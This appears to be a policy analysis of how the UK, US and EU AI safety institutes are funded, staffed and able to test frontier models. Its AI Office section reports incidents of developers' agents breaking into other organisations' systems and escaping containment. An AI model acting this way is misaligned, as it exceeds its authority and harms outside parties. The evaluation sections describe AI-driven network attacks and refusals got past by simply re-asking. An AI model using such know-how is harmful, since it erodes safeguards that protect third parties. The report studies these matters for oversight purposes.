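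Credits are worth less to the lab than the same amount of money, because it can't pay salaries with them or spend Anthropic's credits on a competitor's model. Credits probably also cost the companies less than their face value. Anthropic's entire computing bill, research included, was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, so serving £100 million of credits at normal prices might cost it less than £55 million. If chips are so scarce that the lab's use displaces paying customers, the cost is closer to the full amount. The companies may also benefit, because a lab that builds its tools around their models will probably pay for them when the credits run out.

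The reasons for accepting such help are mostly practical. An institute can test a closed model only on the developer's machines, which costs money. Free access lets the institute give the model more attempts and more time, so it is less likely to miss a dangerous ability. It would also be odd for taxpayers to pay a company's list price to check that company's product. Grants and credits let academics work on models they could not otherwise afford, so more people can contradict a developer. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research, made a similar point about the Alignment Project when she said the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches".

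The case against accepting a company's gifts is that people who rely on them have a reason not to offend the company, even if it never threatens them. A director who hopes for another £100 million might soften a report or choose a safer topic, and outsiders would probably never find out. The company can also see how much the recipient uses its models and, unless the contract prevents it, what the recipient asks them.

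On this reasoning, the Alignment Project looks fairly safe, because the money goes to outside researchers rather than AISI's testers and no single company dominates the fund. The Biosecurity Lab is more exposed, since two companies account for up to two-thirds of its announced resources. Its first tasks are detecting outbreaks and speeding up vaccines, so it has little occasion to criticise either donor. But its remit also covers biological risks "enabled by advances in AI", and its independence will be harder to defend if it has to report that a donor's model makes a biological attack easier.

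AISI would depend on developers even if it accepted nothing from them. Paying full price for every model would not have prevented its 17-day loss of early access in autumn 2026. A legal right of access, like the AI Office's, protects an institute's independence more than refusing credits does.

An institute that bought credits out of its own budget would at least not owe the company a favour. AISI could pay for a lot of testing this way. CAISI has a far smaller budget, so it would find a developer's offer of free use much harder to refuse.

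## What hiring and departure records show about keeping staff

AISI has recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on government pay, so the pay gap does not stop an institute from hiring well. It is much harder to tell how long such people stay, because no official turnover figure is publicly known for AISI, CAISI or the AI Office. The best-documented departure is that of a CAISI director who left after a few days, seemingly over politics rather than pay.

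### AISI's recruits

AISI hired quickly at first. Less than three months after its founding, it had hired people with a combined total of more than 50 years' experience at frontier developers, according to Petropoulos and Reddel's *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, written in autumn 2024. Ten people with about five years each would reach that total. Both AISI and its American counterpart treated hiring people with this experience as a measure of their own performance.

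AISI's best-known recruits have taken its top scientific jobs. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join AISI and became its chief scientist. Jade Leung, chief technology officer until September 2026, had led OpenAI's governance team. According to AISI, Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Adam Beaumont, whom AISI names as interim director, did not come from AI research. He was chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

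Transformer reported that AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, of whom about 90 were technical. By October 2026 it had a little over 100 technical staff, an increase of about ten in 14 months. That increase is compatible with almost any rate of turnover. If 10% of technical staff left each year, AISI would have had to hire about 21 people to grow by ten. If 30% left each year, it would have had to hire about 43.

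Leaders of the AI Security Institute (AISI) say little about salaries when they explain its success. Ian Hogarth, its chair, told Transformer that AISI could act like "great startups within government" because its founders had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, an advert for technical staff, offers "direct lines to No. 10" and the chance to shape both AI development and government policy. The argument is that good researchers want more from a job than a high salary. But Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that the AI Office's salaries would be good in almost any other sector but "don't compete" with what AI experts can earn.

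AISI's recruits partly support the first view. Anyone who left a senior job at Google DeepMind for at most about £145,000 almost certainly took a large pay cut. But a list of recruits leaves out everyone who turned AISI down, and some who joined may find the pay cut harder to accept after two years than at the start. How long recruits stay is therefore a better test of Hogarth's case than how many join.

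Leung's career at AISI is one of the few that outsiders can follow from start to finish. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would give up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of September because of "personal circumstances". She had played a leading role in setting up AISI, so she had probably been there for nearly three years. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, rather than going to a developer.

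This fits Hogarth's view, since Leung still works for AISI and nothing suggests she left her full-time role over money. But AISI lost a full-time technical leader in the same quarter it advertised for help with pay and retention. If everyone at AISI stayed exactly three years, a third of the staff would still leave every year.

Moves from AISI back to developers are harder to trace. The government announced Leung's change of job, but it does not usually announce an engineer's. Transformer learned from LinkedIn posts that at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. Similar searches could find engineers who moved from AISI to OpenAI or Anthropic, but would miss anyone who had not updated their profile.

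### CAISI's changes of director

The American institute also hired a well-known researcher early on, making Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, its head of AI safety within a few months of its founding. Its leadership became much less stable in 2026.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct CAISI, then reversed the decision. Accounts differ on how far the appointment had progressed. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the entry process. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over ties to Anthropic, and the Associated Press story on ABC News also described a director who was hired and fired within days. The department gave no public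 reason. An official thanked Burns and said it had decided to move in a different direction.

The political explanation is convincing because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology without restrictions, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a risk to national security. Burns had also worked at OpenAI, but the reported objection was to Anthropic, so the administration does not seem to have been worried about former employees of AI developers in general. Pay cannot have been the cause, because Burns had already agreed to work for a government salary.

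Burns had reportedly given up Anthropic shares. In the earlier pay example, an engineer who left a developer after two years lost shares worth $800,000. A recruit loses that money even if the new job lasts only four days, which would pay about $3,000 at the top of CAISI's scale. Developer employees considering a senior job at CAISI now have to allow for the possibility that the administration will fall out with their former employer. A fixed term or compensation for early dismissal would address that risk more directly than a higher salary.

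Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during President Trump's first term, resigned as CAISI's director after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July. An official then told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary, although in April the department had introduced Fall simply as the next director. NDTV noted that the administration had not said why Fall resigned.

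There were serious disputes during those three months. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Fall resigned after the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models and lifted them about two weeks later. The timing does not show that the dispute drove Fall out, so the resignation is poor evidence about either pay or politics. If the official's account is right, the resignation is better evidence of bad planning, because the department had three months to find a permanent successor and did not have one ready.

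The acting director of CAISI is Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University. NIST (2026) announced his confirmation as head of NIST on 6 July, and he took on CAISI within three weeks of being sworn in to run the whole agency. CAISI's $10 million is less than 1% of NIST's budget, so CAISI has to compete with the rest of the agency for his attention. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November. Even counting Fall as permanent, CAISI had had a permanent director for only about three of the previous six and a half months.

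SAN counted three testing chiefs lost in about a year but named only Burns and Fall. The Associated Press also mentioned other departures from CAISI, without saying how many people had left or why. These departures may matter more for testing than the changes at the top, because an evaluation can continue under an acting director but not without engineers. A vacancy at the top still makes engineers harder to recruit, because they can't know who will set their priorities. A new director also wouldn't have full control. Reuters relayed that in about April the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre.

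### Two empty posts in Brussels

The AI Office's most visible difficulty has been filling senior posts in the first place. Petropoulos and Reddel wrote that more than 100 days after its launch, the Office had neither a head for its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser. The Commission advertised the adviser's job in November and December 2024. In May 2025, Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* reported that the Commission had received "dozens of applications" but had not appointed anyone. Both posts were still empty in September 2025, more than a year and a half after the Commission set up the Office. It is unclear whether or when the Commission filled them after that.

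The vacancy came at a bad time because the adviser was supposed to concentrate on testing general-purpose models, and the AI Act's duties for the makers of those models began on 2 August 2025. Petropoulos and Reddel expected the adviser to strongly influence whom the Office hired, and thought the Office would struggle to attract other scientists without a well-qualified adviser. If they were right, the vacancy slowed recruitment to several other posts.

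Low pay probably discouraged some candidates, but it can't fully explain why the Commission had appointed no one after five months, since dozens had applied. The Commission's slow procedures must have contributed, and its preference for a European may have too. That preference had already come up in 2023, when the Commission chose an American, Fiona Scott Morton, as chief economist for competition cases, and she withdrew after politicians including President Macron of France objected. Like Burns, she lost a public post for reasons unrelated to her ability or pay.

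The AI Office had more success with junior and mid-level posts, recruiting 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024. The safety unit's first employee was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and AISI. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, so the two bodies were to some extent recruiting from each other. This helps them share methods but does not give governments more testers overall.

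The Office's staff grew from about 100 in May 2025 to more than 125 that September, when it planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year. That would have brought the total to about 160, but the figure given to the European Parliament in 2026 was a little over 140. The Office either recruited fewer people than planned or lost existing staff, and the totals do not show which. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200 people.

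### How much capacity turnover costs

A simple model shows why turnover matters even when an institute replaces everyone who leaves. Suppose that a share *q* of its staff leaves each year and that each replacement takes *t* years to become productive, counting the time the post is empty. An institute with *N* posts then has *qN* departures a year, and each costs *t* years of work. It loses *qNt* years of work out of a possible *N*, so:

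Share of capacity lost = *q* × *t*

If 30% of the staff leave each year and replacements take six months, the institute loses 15% of its capacity (0.30 × 0.5). With 100 technical experts, that is the same as having 15 absent all year.

| Staff leaving each year | Three months to replace | Six months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 7.5% | 15% | 30% |

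Slow hiring can reduce an institute's capacity as much as high turnover does. Suppose a post stays empty for six months and the new recruit then works at half speed for another six. Each departure loses the institute three-quarters of a year of work, so *t* is 0.75. With 20% turnover, it loses 15% of its capacity, the same as an institute with 30% turnover that loses half a year of work per departure. The AI Office, where recruitment takes several months, could therefore recover some capacity by hiring faster, without raising pay.

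Fixed-term contracts set a minimum for *q*. The European Commission's new contract agents can stay at the AI Office for at most six years. Even if nobody leaves early, the Office has to refill each post every six years, so *q* averages at least 17%. If replacing each person takes six months, the Office loses at least 8% of those posts' capacity. CAISI's research scientists can stay for four years before they have to compete again. If none of them won a new appointment, *q* would be at least 25% and the loss at least 12.5%.

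The AI Office may also have to replace many staff at about the same time. If it fills its 40 new posts during 2027 and everyone stays all six years, all 40 contracts will run out during 2033. If replacing each person takes six months, the Office would lose half a year of the group's work. It could avoid this by hiring successors early, but would then pay two people for one post during the handover. Some contract agents may also pass a competition to become permanent officials, which would keep their experience in the Commission, though not necessarily in the AI Office.

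The model also gives a rough estimate of how much an institute should pay to keep people. With 30% turnover and six months to replace each leaver, 100 expert posts provide the work of 85 experts. Halving turnover would raise that to 92.5. Getting the same increase by hiring would take about nine more posts, costing £1.3 million a year at AISI's top rate of £145,000. AISI could therefore spend up to about £13,000 a year on each of its experts to halve turnover and still spend less than it would on the extra posts.

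An extra £13,000 would close only about 3% of the gap between AISI's top pay and the $750,000 developer package in the earlier example, so it might not persuade many people to stay. On these figures, much larger rises for everyone would cost more than they saved. They could still be worthwhile for a few people, because the model wrongly treats all leavers as average. An institute that loses the only engineer who knows how to get the best performance from a new kind of AI model may have to postpone a test or, worse, run it badly. The model also leaves out the time colleagues spend training newcomers, so the true loss is somewhat larger.

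### What case histories can show

None of this gives the actual value of *q* at any of the three institutes, and individual cases cannot provide it. Irving's move shows that AISI can recruit a senior scientist from Google DeepMind, and Burns's dismissal shows that an administration can remove a CAISI director within days. Working out how common either event is would also require knowing how many people in the same position had a different outcome.

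News coverage distorts the picture in two ways. Institutes advertise their recruits, partly to attract more of them, but have no reason to publicise an engineer's resignation. AISI's website lists how many technical staff it has and where they used to work, but not where former staff went. Journalists write about directors and famous researchers, whose careers are unusual. A director may leave because of a change of minister, while a young engineer may leave because a developer offered four times the salary. If two departures from an institute are reported in a year, the total could be two or thirty.

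Even a full list of departures would need careful interpretation. Someone who moves from AISI to the AI Office still works for a government, and someone who leaves at the end of a planned two-year secondment has not quit in frustration. Low turnover may also be a bad sign, since it could mean that developers do not want to hire an institute's staff.

Each institute could settle most of this by publishing a short annual table showing how many technical staff it had at the start of the year, how many of them left during the year, how long they had stayed and what kind of employer they joined. In a group of about 100 people, these totals would not identify anyone. CAISI may be too small to publish where people went without identifying them, but it could still publish how many left.

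### Whether movement to and from developers helps

Some turnover may do more good than harm. Frontier developers change their methods quickly and publish only some of them, so an engineer who left one in 2023 knows little about how it trains models in 2026. Recruiting regularly from developers keeps an institute up to date. Staff who leave for a developer know what government testers look for, which could improve the developer's own tests. An institute that never lost anyone to a developer would probably also find it harder to hire young engineers, who would see the job as the end of a career in industry.

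An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer soon has a reason not to annoy it, which could affect even an honest evaluator's results. Testers must repeatedly judge when to stop trying to elicit a capability, and stopping slightly early produces a more reassuring result. Evaluators may also give former colleagues the benefit of the doubt.

Departures also create a confidentiality problem for AISI, which tests several developers' models before release. An evaluator who moves from AISI to OpenAI may know the weaknesses of an unreleased Anthropic model. If Anthropic expected such moves, it could give AISI less access. The AI Office faces less of this risk because it has legal powers to require access.

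Movement into government therefore looks more clearly useful than movement out of it. A recruit from a developer brings useful knowledge from the first day, and rules on selling shares can remove the most obvious conflict of interest. When someone joins an institute for a year and then leaves for a developer, the institute loses several months of capacity, and the person spends much of the remaining time thinking about the next job. A stay of four or five years has most of the benefits and fewer of the drawbacks. Nobody has yet measured these effects for AI testers, although researchers have studied the same kind of movement at financial regulators.

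A government could reduce the risk by making evaluators wait before they join a company whose models they have tested. But a six-month wait would cost an engineer with the $750,000 package about $375,000, nearly two years' salary at the top of CAISI's scale. Many candidates would refuse a job with that condition. A rule that covered only the people who led the tests would deter fewer candidates, and the institute could pay evaluators their salaries while they waited.

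## What published evaluations show about the institutes' capacity

Published tests are better evidence of an institute's capacity than incomplete staffing records. In 2026 AISI and CAISI both published original findings about powerful models soon after their release, and running the model for one such test can cost less than $2,000. The AI Office has the strongest right of access of the three, but it had not published a test of its own by early December. CAISI stopped publishing test results during the summer, and lack of money does not explain why.

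### How far open models trail closed ones

In July 2026 AISI measured how long the best open-weight models take to match the hacking ability of the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the delay at four to seven months, down from between six and ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The delay gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability and remove its safeguards.

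The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, which range from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that usually require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier.

The higher figure comes from "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A model starts with a foothold in the network and must complete a 32-step attack, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

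AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because AISI has only a few such networks, and a model that gets stuck may be bad at long plans rather than at hacking. The network also has no defenders, and the model faces no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

AISI did not need permission to test the open models. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again. The finding could not change either model's release, because the files were already public and nobody can recall them.

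### One week with Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the model's files by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before that deadline.

The evaluators tested whether K3 could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It never achieved the most serious kind of attack, in which the attacker can run any code on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, a multi-step network attack test, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, so it can break into a small, badly defended network without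 human help once it has a foothold.

Access limited this evaluation more than money did. Because of how K3 was hosted, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and K3's overall cyber score is based on a single benchmark. They had better access to the American closed models, which they tested with system-level safeguards switched off.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. When UK AISI and CAISI last updated the assessment, on 12 August, they had reported no change by Moonshot in response.

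AISI also tested two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing. These jumps prompted international warnings to improve defences. Developers may fix problems that AISI reports to them privately, but outsiders can rarely trace a fix to a particular test.

### Persuasion experiments

AISI has also published a study in *Science* of how conversational AI changes people's minds. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the listener. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

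This study did not depend on early access. It examined a general ability rather than a new product, so no launch date limited the time available. The main expense was probably people. If each participant received £2, the total would be about £154,000, or 0.2% of AISI's budget for 2025/26.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. According to DeepSeek's own figures, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind.

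CAISI used nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software tools in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A government with no tests of its own would have seen only the smaller gap. DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited it, or its model may have learned from public questions.

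To combine the benchmarks, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes:

Chance of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

It then finds the values that best fit the results and converts each model's ability into a score, where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of success, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

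CAISI's job includes promoting American AI, which is a reason to be suspicious of its finding that a Chinese model lags. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that the model was cheaper than a comparable American one on five of seven benchmarks. AISI, which has no duty to promote American AI, put the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks. The two institutes measured different things, but both found a larger gap than DeepSeek's figures implied.

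CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on rented chips and needed no help from the company. The result came too late to affect the release, as with AISI's open-model tests, but it could affect who uses the model. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports testing of AI that federal agencies may buy.

### What one evaluation costs

Developers charge for model use by the token, a unit of text that is often shorter than a word. Suppose an institute sets 100 tasks and allows ten attempts at each, with 10 million tokens per attempt at $10 per million:

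100 × 10 × 10 × $10 = $100,000

At 100 million tokens per attempt, the test costs $1 million, a tenth of CAISI's maximum yearly budget.

The $10 price is much too high for AISI's tests, however. A 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 at list prices, or $0.85 per million tokens. The cost is probably this low because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step, and developers charge far less for text the model has recently processed. In May 2026, for example, DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens for new input but less than 1.5 cents for repeated input. AISI put the cost of a full run with DeepSeek's model at $1.19.

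The table applies both prices to AISI's published token limits and to the example. The costs are for testing one model.

| Design | Maximum tokens | Cost at $0.85 per million | Cost at $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's short tasks: 70 tasks, 5 attempts, 2.5 million tokens each | 875 million | $740 | $8,750 |
| The Last Ones: 10 runs of 100 million tokens | 1 billion | $850 | $10,000 |
| AISI's full set of 96 short tasks, one attempt at 50 million tokens each | 4.8 billion | $4,100 | $48,000 |
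| Example with 10 million tokens per attempt | 10 billion | $8,500 | $100,000 |
| Example with 100 million tokens per attempt | 100 billion | $85,000 | $1 million |

The first two rows, which make up AISI's published test of a model, total about $1,600. CAISI's limits are also modest. It allowed 1 million tokens per task on its main cyber benchmark, in a count that gives more weight to more expensive tokens. Even at $10 per million tokens, one attempt at each of the 285 challenges would cost less than $3,000.

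An institute that runs an open model itself pays for chips by the hour instead. If CAISI had rented 16 chips for all of April at an assumed $4 an hour each, it would have paid about $46,000, or 0.5% of its yearly maximum.

Five experts at the top of CAISI's pay scale, with 30% added for pensions and other expenses, cost about $107,000 a month, more than any bill in the table at AISI's actual price. Newer models may cost more and longer tasks will use more tokens, but for now an institute spends its money mainly on the people who build the tests and check the results. Sharing tests saves some of that money, as the two institutes did with The Last Ones.

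### What the AI Office has asked for

The AI Office has used its new powers mostly to request information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained those powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen told Euractiv, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent theft of their models and monitor use after release. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' advice. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

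In October the Office turned to the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cited a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked about every case in which a model had escaped containment, including whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies' answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the questions led to any new safeguards. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts a developer's internal testing beyond the Office's reach, which would leave the Office little power over these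 incidents.

The EU has used its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to test frontier models. Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved partners in June. ENISA was testing it by 10 September and already had access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Euronews highlighted the delay in *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Brussels spent part of that time negotiating, and ENISA's tests came too late to influence the first release.

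The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission set a deadline for access to a model, including its source code and weights, without negotiating. Its testers can have all the access that the developer's employees have, and more. The Commission can also require the developer to turn off logs that would reveal what the testers are doing.

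The Office still seems to be working out how to use these powers. On 27 November, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside testers work inside a company for an extended period. Topics include how long the testers should stay, what they may publish and when a company may delay publication. Martino Lena (2026) notes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that Hungary has proposed placing EU teams inside developers. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing, a post still vacant in September 2025.

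### CAISI's silence and the White House

CAISI had stopped publishing its research by 8 November 2026, according to the Associated Press story on ABC News. It did still issue draft guidance on measuring uplift that month. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why it no longer released reports on how safely AI systems performed. CAISI's last public test of a model appears to be the Kimi K3 assessment of 23 July.

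A lack of money is unlikely to have caused the halt. CAISI published its DeepSeek and Kimi K3 results in the same fiscal year that Congress began asking about the halt, so the same $10 million maximum applied throughout. Departures of staff and directors may have contributed, but CAISI has not publicly explained it.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A White House official had already told The Information, in a report relayed by Reuters, that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped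 for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts".

In about April, the commerce secretary invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI. CAISI then published its assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, so the timing does not prove that the White House stopped publication. But all three models were Chinese, so these reports do not show that CAISI was free to publish unfavorable findings about a new American model.

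CAISI may still be testing models privately, since it has a role in the administration's plans for pre-release tests. Private results can help officials and developers, but nobody else can use them to check a developer's claims. In September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. Published tests would have given the public one way to judge whether the companies were keeping their promises.

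### Whether access or money matters more

Evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that a lack of access, time and independence limits testing more than a lack of money does. A few thousand dollars pays for enough tokens to produce a useful result. More money would not have given the institutes fuller access to Kimi K3 in its first week, shortened ENISA's wait for Mythos 5 or prevented AISI's 17-day loss of early access. It might not have kept CAISI publishing either.

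The AI Office is the main counterexample. Since August it has had a legal right to the access that the other institutes must request, but in November it was still asking outsiders how embedded testing should work. Four months is too short to call this a failure, but a right of access produces no results until skilled people use it. Martino Lena argues that even with access, the Office depends on developers' ideas of what counts as "safe", what makes an evaluation conclusive and when to stop testing. The Office would need experienced evaluators to challenge those choices, and money to hire them.

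How much an institute can test in the time available also depends partly on money. When a developer offers only a week, a larger team can run several kinds of test at once. But the institute must have hired the people and built the tests beforehand, so a grant in the week of a release would help little.

Some people argue that closeness to the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more funds. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The argument about prominence is plausible, because the White House reportedly got two companies to withhold new models from AISI by asking them, and the same influence could win CAISI earlier and fuller access. The argument about funds is weaker, because the administration had already asked Congress for $28.0 million by June, months before news of the officials' move.

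Prominence and money would improve what CAISI can tell the president, but they would help the public only if CAISI could publish results that embarrassed an American developer or the White House. A written rule requiring CAISI to publish a summary of every completed evaluation within a fixed time, with secret details removed, would cost little and protect its independence better than a larger budget would.

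## What other regulators' experience shows about pay and funding

Financial regulators have long had to compete for staff with much richer firms. *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2014) found that American finance paid about twice as much as its regulators, and more than that at the top. Congress responded to the pay gap by allowing several regulators to pay above the ordinary civil service scale, known as off-scale pay. Britain lets its financial regulators charge a levy on the firms they supervise. Off-scale pay probably helped the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) keep staff, but neither off-scale pay nor a levy solved the shortage of specialists.

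### How American regulators left the ordinary pay scale

Banking regulators were the first to gain the power to set salaries above the federal ceiling. Congress gave them this power in 1989, after a wave of failures among savings and loan associations (home-loan lenders). The regulators could pay for the increases themselves because they charge fees to the banks they supervise.

The SEC, which polices the stock markets, stayed on the ordinary federal pay scale until 2002. According to the SEC's *Pay Parity Implementation*, the plan it sent to Congress that March, staff at the banking regulators earned up to 40% more than SEC staff. In fiscal 2000, the SEC lost 13.8% of its permanent staff, twice the government-wide rate, and 17.5% of its attorneys. In 2001, more law students declined its job offers than accepted them.

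The SEC had already tried cheaper remedies. In 1992 it got permission to pay experienced attorneys and accountants about 10% more. Turnover fell at first, but from 1994 other federal employees received annual supplements for local labour costs. Staff on the special rates could not receive these supplements as well, so their advantage disappeared. The SEC also paid a small number of people retention allowances of 5–20% of base pay, but ten of them still left in fiscal 2000. AISI's technical allowance could erode in a similar way, since it shrank when base salaries rose in 2026.

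The SEC waited about 14 years for a permanent, funded solution to its pay problem. It sent Congress its first study of the problem in December 1988, and the president signed the law on higher pay in January 2002, but the law provided no money. GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002), an audit for Congress, mentions an experienced attorney who was about to leave because the increase had not arrived. The new scale took effect in May 2002, and Congress funded it in the fiscal 2003 budget.

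### What the SEC got for the money

Turnover at the SEC fell sharply after 2000. The agency's chairman, William Donaldson, put it at 1.5% in fiscal 2003 and credited higher salaries, better benefits and other changes, according to Government Executive's *Chairman says filling vacant SEC jobs has been difficult* (2004). An official estimate quoted in Going Concern's *The SEC's Attrition Rate is Up* put turnover at 6.4% in fiscal 2022, still less than half the 2000 rate.

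| Fiscal year | Share of SEC staff who left | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 13.8% | Ordinary federal pay, strong private job market |
| 2001 | 8.5% | Special rates for some staff from March, weaker economy |
| 2003 | 1.5% | Off-scale pay |
| 2022 | 6.4% (estimate) | Off-scale pay |
| 2025 | 18% | Off-scale pay, government-wide drive to cut staff |

Off-scale pay cannot explain the whole improvement. Over two-fifths of the fall between 2000 and 2003 came before the new scale existed, when the technology boom had ended and private jobs were harder to find. The figures also lack a comparison group, so they don't show how many people would have stayed if pay had not changed.

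Even so, a smaller reduction would have been valuable. The SEC told the GAO that a new employee took about two years to become fully productive. If output rises steadily from zero over those two years, the agency loses a year of work with each departure. It would then lose about 14% of its capacity at 13.8% turnover and about 6% at 6.4%.

Specialist posts were harder to fill. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004) reports that the SEC created 842 posts after Congress raised its budget to $716 million for fiscal 2003. Between September 2003 and March 2004 it reduced its vacancies from 782 to 454, but the division that reviews company accounts filled only 56 of its 193. Accountants were scarce because a new law had increased companies' demand for them and created a separate body to oversee auditors, which was also hiring. The SEC received its budget more than four months into the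 fiscal year and could not spend $120 million of it, about a sixth.

After a pay increase at the Securities and Exchange Commission, staff were more satisfied with their pay than staff had been in 2001, but less satisfied with supervision and with the system for appraising their work. These findings come from the GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), which 388 attorneys, accountants and examiners answered. The survey left out anyone hired in the previous three years, so it shows how the increase affected existing staff rather than recruits.

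The SEC's pay did not protect it from politics either. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), 871 people left in fiscal 2025, most of them through incentives offered as part of the administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce. Only 272 people, or 5.5% of the staff, left for other reasons. That figure understates ordinary turnover, since some who took the incentives would have left anyway. But it suggests that the SEC still paid well enough to keep most people, and that the government could reduce the staff despite that pay.

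### Britain's levy on financial firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises about 50,000 firms, which fund it through a levy. Its staff are not civil servants, so the pay ranges that constrain AISI do not apply to them.

A levy lets a regulator grow without competing for tax revenue. In 2013 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which checks that banks and insurers are financially sound, replaced a single regulator. The National Audit Office's *Regulating financial services* (2014) gives their combined forecast cost for 2013/14 as £664 million, 24% more than their predecessor cost the year before, and firms paid the difference. The FCA later charged firms an extra £35 million over four years to pay for its reorganisation.

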